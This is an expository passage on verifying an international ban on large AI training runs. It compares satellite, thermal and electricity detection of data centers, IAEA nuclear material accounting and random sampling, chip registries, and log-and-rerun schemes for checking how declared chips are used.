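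## Whether a data center can be found from outside

A large training run can use as much energy as a small nuclear explosion releases. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt each. At the speed assumed earlier, 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a chip does 5 × 10^11 operations per joule. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement, therefore takes about 2 trillion joules, roughly the energy of 500 tonnes of TNT. The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions of that size.

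However, a thousand H100s would need 23 days to use this much energy, which would leave the building as waste heat at a steady 1 MW, within the range of a large hospital or hotel. Training therefore has no signature comparable to an explosion's, so an outside observer has to look for the facility instead. The main possible signs are its buildings and cooling equipment, heat, electricity use and network traffic.

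### Buildings and cooling equipment

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centers based mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* distinguishes these sites from other big buildings by their combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

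Warehouses are the most common look-alike for data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests checking the edges of the building, since a large hall with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Data center features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, but they vary a lot between sites. In China, for example, substations are often indoors.

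The search for a data center usually starts with a hint about its location. For example, Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Repeated images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. Analysts concluded that the first building was operating by June 2025, because it was complete and the turning fans on its cooling towers had left colored streaks in the image. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above the towers. One zone lacks the cooling capacity typical of AI work, which suggests it is used for ordinary computing.

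Analysts can also estimate a data center's size from its cooling equipment. They count the units and fans, and use a statistical model fitted to hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units, then divide by an overhead factor to get the power of the computing equipment, because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

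Mistakes about the type of equipment cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are also difficult to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips use more power in less space.

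To estimate computing capacity from power, analysts also need to know which chips a data center uses. Horinger uses 170 MW for an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI gives 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does. Analysts usually infer the chip type from the owner's known purchases, because satellite images don't show it.

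Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists replies that analysts can still use the images to roughly estimate capacity and independently check construction. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power consumption but right about chips.

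Satellites can photograph a country without the host state's permission. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars a square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing an area the size of China once would cost about $140 million, close to the test-ban commission's budget for 2026. Analysts would still have to interpret the images, and the cheapest ones might not be sharp enough to identify a data center.

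Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace. According to SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live*, a drone flight in July 2026 found a 100 MW hall in Oklahoma running at least two weeks before its reported startup date, while the company's satellite monitoring had shown only incremental change. SynMax sells this kind of information, so it has an interest in the comparison.

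### Heat and electricity

Unlike ordinary satellite images, which rely on reflected sunlight, thermal images record heat directly and can be taken by day or night. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them particularly promising because the heat from a data center's many chips is difficult to mask. Like other satellite images, they require no cooperation from the host.

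SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, published a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters (SatVu, 2025). The company says the image showed activity at the site almost in real time. But the site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, whose machines also turn large amounts of electricity into heat around the clock. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu wants to use the same method to monitor steelworks, cement kilns and oil and gas operations. Thermal images can show that a facility is active, but an analyst needs other evidence to tell what it is used for.

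Electricity records also can't identify an AI facility on their own, although a power company can easily notice a 10 MW load. A data center draws a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

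Ordinary data centers also make AI data centers harder to identify. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Most of those would do ordinary computing. Millions of commercial buildings in the United States alone also draw about as much power as a 0.1 MW data center.

If monitors knew exactly how much electricity reached a facility, they could estimate the number of operations its chips performed. Wasil and colleagues warn that such measurements may be precise enough to detect only large violations. They classify energy monitoring as a national technical means, since a state could obtain another's grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as dependent on the power company's cooperation, an assumption that seems more realistic for routine monitoring.

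Electricity data would be most useful in combination with images, because each helps rule out candidates that the other would leave in. An unusual load may distinguish a building that looks ordinary in images, and images may show that a large load belongs to a paper mill.

### Network traffic and vibration

Training produces one distinctive pattern, which is heavy, regular traffic between the chips in a cluster as they constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. But this traffic stays on the facility's internal network, where an outside observer can't measure it. The facility's outside connection carries things like software updates and downloads of training data. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this external traffic as modest and intermittent, a weak signal at best, and many ordinary businesses download software and data too. Intelligence agencies can sometimes monitor such traffic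 without the host's consent, but how well this would work on an AI facility is not public.

Compressors and fans also cause vibrations and noise, though other machinery vibrates too, and computing equipment gives off electromagnetic emissions. The sensors for these have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a country. The seismic network is not comparable in this respect, because it needs no prior suspicion.

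### How small a facility can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked at what size each method stops working. The table combines their description of the cooling equipment with the time each facility would need for a forbidden training run, at the speed assumed above. The proposed training limits they list range from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP, so the table gives times for both.

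| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building this small | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the facility fits in a 12-meter container | Under 8 months | Over 600 years |

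The argument that data centers of the largest size can be found is that their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. Ten thousand H100s fit in about 2,000 square meters, but they need a type of cooling plant that is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of tall towers next to it is therefore suspicious. But 3 percent of a million buildings is 30,000, so analysts have to distinguish these large towers from the smaller rooftop units that some ordinary buildings have.

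At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data center's cooling equipment no longer looks out of place, because air-cooled chillers are common on mid-size commercial buildings. At 100 H100-equivalents, the data center uses a type of cooling unit found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. Sharper images would not help much, because nothing on the outside is distinctive.

The main test of these estimates is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognizing data centers in satellite images. Buskirk had trained software for the same task in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (2016). Koopmanschap and Barten report that Clymer's classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The annotation for the smallest describes it as a small university cluster.

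Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites in the sample, and a perfect score is weak evidence if that number is small. If there were 20, for instance, the classifier could still miss up to 14 percent of such sites, at 95 percent confidence. Likewise, the classifier missed all four small sites, but at the same confidence level it could still find about half of such sites. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

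The rate of false alarms matters just as much in a search. If the software examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, investigators would have to check 10,000 buildings that are not data centers, at least seven times the estimated number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate for the classifier.

They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, and that smaller facilities may be detectable with more effort or with intelligence agencies' methods. But the figure could be too optimistic for some designs. Amazon's buildings without visible fans can hold more than 10,000 chips, and nobody designed them to evade an inspector. 10 MW is best treated as a rough estimate of the detection threshold for satellite images. There is much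 less evidence for it than for the test-ban network's threshold, which is based on decades of recordings.

### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's catalogue is a larger test, though Epoch compiles it to inform the public about the industry rather than to catch cheats. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its sites housed 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share was about the same when the catalogue started in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large US sites then had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide.

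Coverage has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports covering 44 percent of global AI computing capacity across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing capacity exists.

The other half is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, covers mostly the United States, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The share roughly tripled in a year as the group added sites, so more work would probably raise it further. But open sources may not reveal some of the missing capacity at all. Epoch AI says that it could miss many data centers below 100 MW and that together they might hold significant computing capacity.

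The catalogue is also weak evidence about facilities near the 10 MW threshold. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment in total, or about 157 MW each on average. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual features. Most of Epoch AI's discoveries also began with company announcements, news reports or earlier databases, and an undeclared facility would probably leave fewer such leads.

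### A lasting object and a momentary act

A data center is in one respect easier to find than a nuclear test, because it stays where it is. A monitoring station that is out of service during an explosion can't record it later, but analysts can search for a data center over months, return to a suspicious building with new images, and compare these with permits or electricity records. They also have extra time during construction. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first sign of operation.

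Most of this time comes before any forbidden training, which can be quick. A facility with 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's upper limit in less than three days, so a monitor that found the building only after it opened might be too late to prevent the run.

The disadvantage is that a data center's signature reveals its computing capacity but not whether it is being used for a forbidden training run. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, is itself a violation of a test ban. A hall full of AI chips may be serving customers, training a permitted model or training a prohibited one, and its cooling towers look the same in all three cases. Epoch AI often can't find out which company is using a site, let alone for what. Data centers also don't leak anything comparable to the radioactive xenon from a nuclear test that would show their chips had trained a model.

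Outside observation alone can reveal a violation only if the facility's existence is forbidden, for example because the state hasn't declared it or because it exceeds a permitted size. For a declared facility, the monitor needs records or access. An agreement could require data centers, once identified, to produce logs of how they have been used, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The IAEA already uses satellite images in a similar supporting role. Wasil and colleagues note that its staff use them to evaluate states' reports on their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

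The value of outside detection depends on the limit a ban sets. A single facility with fewer than 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so under that limit satellites could find most sites that matter. The 12-meter container would need less than eight months to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Satellites cannot enforce MIRI's separate cap on unmonitored hardware, because the cap of 16 H100-equivalents is about 1/600 of the size at which cooling equipment becomes distinctive. The gap between what satellites can detect and what a ban must cover would widen if better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

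### Hidden facilities

These thresholds apply only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A facility of 100,000 could reach even the 10^27 limit in under eight months. They stress that their estimate is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment and much of what intelligence agencies can do is secret.

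The published successes do little to reduce this uncertainty, because the owners of those data centers didn't mind being found. Companies such as Google and Amazon want permits, customers and grid connections, and they often announce their projects. The record of detecting North Korea's nuclear tests has the same weakness, since North Korea announced them. A search that finds nothing should make other governments somewhat more confident that a state is complying, but how much more depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

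Researchers who design verification systems for AI therefore don't rely mainly on images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists satellite images and open sources among the less robust supplements to its six main methods. These include whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies, all of which could help reveal a hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory onward "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable because few companies can make the chips, whereas a data center can be almost anywhere.

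## Accounting for declared nuclear material and declared AI chips

Tracking chips from the factory onward would be a form of accounting, which the IAEA has done for nuclear material since the early 1960s. Its inspectors use statistical rules to decide how much of the declared material they have to measure. Much of this could carry over to chips, which are easier to count than plutonium. Finding out what a chip has been computing is harder, and nuclear safeguards are a less useful precedent for that.

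### The material balance

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The state declares this material, and the operator of each plant keeps records of every batch. The IAEA uses the plant's design to define material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure the nuclear material that enters or leaves and, when necessary, all the nuclear material inside.

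At intervals, usually once a year, the operator takes stock and closes the balance:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and holds 590 kg at the end. According to the records, it should hold 600 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. Receipts here include plutonium that forms inside a reactor, and shipments include measured waste and losses from radioactive decay.

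A shortage of 10 kg does not show that anyone has taken plutonium, because no scale or laboratory analysis is perfectly accurate. The IAEA estimates the error in each of the four terms, combines these errors into a standard deviation for the whole balance, and tests whether measurement error could explain the shortage. It also follows the results over several years, since losses that keep adding up are more suspicious than a shortage one year and a surplus the next.

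To judge how much missing material matters, inspectors compare it with the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the IAEA gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
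| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. The amounts in the last two rows are much larger because a state would have to enrich the uranium or irradiate the material in a reactor before it could build a weapon. That extra work also takes time, so the IAEA sets a looser timeliness goal for such material.

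### When the error is larger than a bomb

At a large plant, the balance can be too imprecise to reveal the loss of a significant quantity. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent, the uncertainty in the balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Such a balance can reliably detect only large diversions. Suppose the IAEA investigates any shortage above a threshold that an honest plant would exceed in only 5 percent of years. With a standard deviation of 80 kg, the threshold is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. If the state takes 8 kg, the chance of an investigation rises from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The state would have to take about 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs, for the balance alone to have a 95 percent chance of triggering an investigation.

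The IAEA calls this method of cheating "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The state doesn't need to falsify its stock records, because it relies on measurement error to explain the shortage. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that such diversion is unlikely to be detected when a plant's inventory or throughput is very large.

More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. The same plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1 percent measurement error is 6.7 kg. If the stock inside the machinery added no further error, a monthly test with the same 5 percent rate of false alarms would detect the loss of 8 kg in a single month about one time in three. But a plant with no losses would then have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. A state could also spread the theft of 8 kg over a year by taking two-thirds of a kilogram each month. Random errors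 partly cancel over many measurements, but systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, do not, so they could conceal a slow loss for a long time.

The error grows with the size of the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. A plant that handled 80 kg a year with the same 1 percent error would have an uncertainty of 0.8 kg, a tenth of a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore needs other evidence for large plants. In the late 1980s, it began working with the operator and the Japanese authorities on Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. They developed unattended monitoring and sampling equipment while engineers were still designing and building the plant.

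### Seals, cameras and design checks

Remeasuring everything at every visit would be slow, so inspectors seal containers they have already measured. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container since. A passive seal is a single-use device with a unique number, attached to a loop of metal wire or optical fiber. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop continuously and logs each opening and closing. If both the seal and the container are intact at the next visit, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement.

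Cameras cover the time when no inspector is present. If a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again. The break or gap doesn't prove that material has left, since a worker may have damaged the seal by accident. Where measuring again would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two such safeguards together so that it can still rely on one if the other fails.

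Design checks make it harder for a state to build a way around these measures. A state has to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a new facility, and details of the layout and expected flow of material before any material arrives. Inspectors then compare the building with the declared design. An undeclared pipe or exit could let plutonium bypass the points where the operator measures it, and the rest of the accounts would look normal.

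### Random sampling

A state can also cheat by falsifying its records. If it empties a few cans of plutonium but still lists them as full, the records will balance. Inspectors can detect the loss only by measuring an emptied can, and since they don't know which cans were emptied, they choose at random.

The IAEA calculates the number of items to check with the formula

n = N(1 − b^(1/d)),

where N is the number of items, d is the number of falsified ones, and b is the accepted chance of missing all of them. The reasoning is that each falsified item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all d stay out is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

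Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. To steal 8 kg, a state has to empty four. For a 90 percent chance of catching this, b is 0.1, and the formula gives 43.8, so inspectors have to check 44 cans. The same rule works for chips that an owner lists but no longer has:

| Items on the list | Missing items | Items to check for a 90 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cans of 2 kg | 4 | 44 |
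| 100,000 chips | 1,000 | About 230 |
| 100,000 chips | 16 | About 13,400 |
| 20.2 million chips | 1,000 | About 46,500 |

Sampling is very efficient when a state has to falsify a noticeable share of the list. A small team could check 230 chips in a short visit. Sampling is much less efficient against small thefts. To notice that 16 of 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check more than one in eight of the chips.

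The last row uses an estimate of the world's total stock of frontier AI chips. If a theft of 1,000 chips could have happened anywhere, inspectors would have to spread their sample over every site, which would take about 200 times as much work as checking a single site of 100,000 chips.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize a falsified item when they check it. Instead of emptying four cans, a state could take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans. Every can in the sample would then be short, but only by 4 percent, which a quick radiation check might miss. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among different methods, with quick checks to find empty containers and slower, more precise ones to find small shortages.

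This problem mostly disappears with chips, because nobody can remove 4 percent of a chip and leave the rest working as before. But a state could still use other tricks. With nuclear material, it could replace missing fuel with dummies or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. With AI chips, it might put a cheap processor in the casing of an expensive one or show the same chips at two sites. To prevent this, an inspector would need to verify each chip's identity, for example by having it answer a cryptographic challenge, and seal the racks until the count was complete.

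### A registry of chips

The nuclear material in a reprocessing plant is in liquids and powders, which an operator has to measure. Chips are separate objects that an operator can count, so if the operator is honest, the count should match the records exactly. This makes chips more like the missiles in US–Russian arms treaties. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that those treaties tracked each missile from its entry into the accounts until its destruction or conversion. The parties regularly exchanged lists and visited sites to check part of them. They also permanently monitored missile factories to count the missiles that came out.

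The table compares the nuclear steps with possible counterparts for chips. The chip column combines existing proposals with direct analogies, and no such system for chips exists yet.

| Step | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Start of full accounting | Uranium pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant that produced it | A new chip leaves the production line |
| Declaration | The state reports the type, quantity and location of its material | The owner reports the model, identity and location of each chip |
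| Accounting area | Material balance area | Monitored data center |
| Balance | Measured quantities, with an error | A count, which should be exact |
| Seals and cameras | On containers and in storage areas | On server racks and in computer halls |
| Design check | Does the plant match its declared layout? | Do the power supply, cooling and cabling match the declared number of chips? |
| Random sampling | Measure some of the containers | Verify the identity of some of the chips |

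A registry that starts at the factory is practical because very few companies can make advanced chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need. All of these manufacturers depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Monitors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data center. If a factory refused, the parties to the agreement could try to stop its production and deny it new machines.

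Chip accounting has a better starting point than nuclear accounting in some ways. Uranium ore exists in many countries, and full IAEA accounting doesn't begin until after mining and purification. Plutonium also forms inside reactors, so inspectors have to calculate how much there should be. A data center can't produce new chips, but it does lose old ones, and the owner could report a working chip as broken and send it elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with waste, because an operator can overstate how much material it discarded to conceal a theft. For chips, a simple remedy is to let an inspector see any chip reported as broken before anyone destroys it.

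Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking, and only three include inspections of chip factories.

### Existing chips and their owners

A factory registry would not cover the chips that companies have already sold. The initial declaration of those chips has to be right, and someone has to check it. In the data that Koopmanschap and Barten used in July 2026, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78 percent) to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without identifying the owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

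Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a cluster with even 1 percent of that many chips could exceed MIRI's training limit within days.

Knowing which company owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in, and Epoch AI had located far fewer chips than it had traced to owners. However, open-source researchers reached the 78 percent without any legal powers. A treaty body could demand sales records from manufacturers and compare them with customers' purchase records, much as the IAEA compares one plant's shipments with the next plant's receipts. Manufacturers know their first buyers, so the main difficulty would probably be resale and smuggling.

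### Moving chips into monitored sites

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition consolidate existing chips into monitored facilities as well as keep a registry. None of the other seven proposals in the comparison includes consolidation. It would be disruptive for owners, but it would greatly reduce the number of places inspectors have to visit. It would also make it possible to cut the power to a whole facility at once if there were a problem.

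Consolidation makes a violation easier to define. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it had been used for.

The allowance creates a gap. Sixty-three owners could each legally keep 16 chips, for a total of just over 1,000. If they moved the chips into one building, that cluster could exceed the draft's training limit within a month. The IAEA also exempts small quantities of nuclear material, but a state has to request the exemption, and the agreement limits the total amount exempted. A comparable rule for chips would limit the total number outside monitored facilities in each country, or at least keep those chips in the registry so that inspectors could notice an unusual series of sales.

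In 2023, Baker roughly estimated the cost of inspecting data center chips for compliance with rules on computationally intensive training. Direct inspection costs, including interruptions to the facilities, would be similar to or lower than those that states already accept for nuclear safeguards. That supports a registry of large clusters, but it is weak evidence about the cost of a rule that reaches down to 16 chips. At a site of 100,000 chips, the sampling formula alone requires about 60 times as many checks to detect 16 missing chips as to detect 1,000.

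### Which nuclear tools could be copied soon

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. It considers how technically complex each tool would be, whether it requires international cooperation, who would be willing to run it, and how soon it could start. It discusses three of the tools in detail and gives each a different overall rating.

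The IAEA's database of public information gets a high rating. Its software searches twice a day for news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activities. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding what it finds. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI activities without permission from any government or company, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers already does part of this work.

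Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about trade in uranium concentrate, or report monthly or quarterly instead of yearly. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of how much computation they used. Krawec thinks they might do so to avoid stricter regulation, but the reporting would continue only while they were willing.

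The physical inventory listing, which itemizes all the nuclear material at a facility, gets a low rating. The AI version would be a confidential list of every chip, memory unit and piece of networking and cooling equipment in a data center. The idea is simple, but no international body has the power to demand such a list.

Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool now, not how much it would help catch a violation. Chip accounting depends most on the inventory, which has a low rating, because inspectors have nothing to sample without an itemized list. Public databases and voluntary reports are useful mainly for checking that list. The inventory's low rating reflects a political obstacle more than a technical one. An agreement like MIRI's would create the missing authority, and the inventory would then be one of the easier parts to implement.

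### What a declared chip is doing

Inspectors can largely tell whether a state is diverting plutonium to weapons by knowing where the plutonium is. A state that has plutonium it should have reported and didn't is already in violation. Declared plutonium sealed in storage can't be in a bomb. The state would have to remove it to make a weapon, and the accounts are designed to reveal that.

A state can use a declared chip for forbidden work without removing it from its rack or breaking a seal, and the inventory will still be correct. Chip accounting can therefore show that a state has no extra hardware, but not whether it is using its declared hardware within the rules.

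The closest nuclear parallel is the misuse of a declared reactor. An operator could put undeclared uranium into the reactor, wait until some of it turned into plutonium, and remove it. Inspectors can look for this by studying operating records, including how much heat the reactor produced, and by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths to collect traces of material that doesn't fit the declared work. This parallel suggests that verifying the use of chips isn't an entirely new kind of problem, but the physical evidence is much weaker because a forbidden training run leaves a file rather than plutonium that the operator has to process and hide.

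Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing inference from training. Inspectors would also need to know how many operations each training run used, because smaller runs would remain legal.

### Logged snapshots and re-run training

The best-known scheme for checking this comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It relies on the fact that training is a sequence of calculations, which someone else can repeat. The scheme works roughly as follows:

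1. From time to time, each chip logs a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights. If the weights change, the fingerprint almost certainly changes too, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the code, the settings, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights at many points along the way.
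3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their logs. The developer has to show which declared run each fingerprint came from.
4. To check that the transcript is genuine, inspectors choose segments of the run, start from the saved weights at the beginning of each, and repeat the training. The result should match the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences.
5. Monitors track chips from the factory onward, so that a developer can't avoid all this by using chips that nobody knows about.

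Inspectors can apply the same sampling rule as before to the logs. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who read the logs of about 230 randomly chosen chips would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one that took part. This assumes that every chip in the run logged at least one fingerprint and that the owner couldn't switch off or alter the log.

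Re-running also takes little computation when many segments are false. Suppose a transcript consists of 1,000 segments and the developer has invented 100 of them. By the formula, inspectors need to repeat only 23 segments, or 2.3 percent of the original computation, to have a 90 percent chance of finding a false one. If only one segment is false, however, they would have to repeat 900. A single false segment might be enough to cheat, because a developer could train a model secretly, then insert its weights into the transcript of an innocent run as if one ordinary step had produced them. Inspectors could look for this by comparing consecutive copies of the weights and repeating the segments with the largest changes first.

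Shavit's scheme was a design, and parts of it depended on solving open problems. Baker cited it the same year as a sign that chip-based verification may be technically feasible.

### Accounting for operations

Re-running a segment shows that the declared training happened as the developer described, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors need something like a material balance for computation. They would estimate how many operations a facility could have performed and subtract the operations in its declared work to find how many remain unexplained.

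Baker and colleagues include this kind of accounting in one of their six verification methods. Power meters and other sensors would show how hard the chips had worked, and a separate, secure cluster would repeat parts of the declared work. Inspectors would check whether the declared work added up to the total.

This balance has the same weakness as the one for plutonium. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations a year. If inspectors could measure this to within 1 percent, which would be very good, the uncertainty would be 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is more than the 10^24 that MIRI's draft allows for any training run, so a year's measurement error at a medium-sized data center could conceal a forbidden run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it could conceal about 16 such runs.

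A dishonest owner could increase the uncertainty by pretending its software was inefficient. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, and how close they get depends on the program. Suppose the declared work needs only 80 percent of the chips' time, but the owner claims it needs 100 percent. The site with 10,000 H100s would then have about 3 × 10^25 operations a year to spare, enough for 30 forbidden runs. Baker and colleagues therefore list predicting a program's best possible efficiency, and the power use that goes with it, among the problems researchers still have to solve.

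Inspectors could use logs on individual chips to detect some cases that the total would not reveal. Hiding a run of 10^24 operations in 1 percent of a 10,000-chip site would occupy 100 chips for almost eight months. Inspectors would have to read the logs of about 228 randomly chosen chips to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. Nuclear safeguards combine methods in the same way, with a material balance for the whole plant and random checks on individual containers.

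### What is ready and what inspectors could do instead

Baker and colleagues assessed how close each method is to practical use. The table summarizes their findings for the methods that verify chip use.

| Method | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Some versions are common, because they protect against hackers | Proof that a chip matches its published design and that software can't disguise its work; replacements for insecure chips |
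| Network taps that read the traffic between chips | Some versions could be added to existing chips | A reliable way to reconstruct the work from the traffic; suitable devices; secure clusters for the analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of declared work | Sensors could be added to existing chips | Good predictions of efficiency and power use; tests for data and code designed to fool the re-run; tamper-proof enclosures |
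| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Usable with relatively little preparation | Evidence of how well they work |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have considerable redundancy in how they verify compliance, because each method could provide evidence on its own. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. But they warn that a determined state could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers and engineers make substantial progress. They published their working paper in 2025 without formal peer review.

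Their conclusions also apply only to large-scale computing, which they define as using thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times MIRI's limit. A method that works at their scale could therefore miss a smaller run that MIRI's draft forbids.

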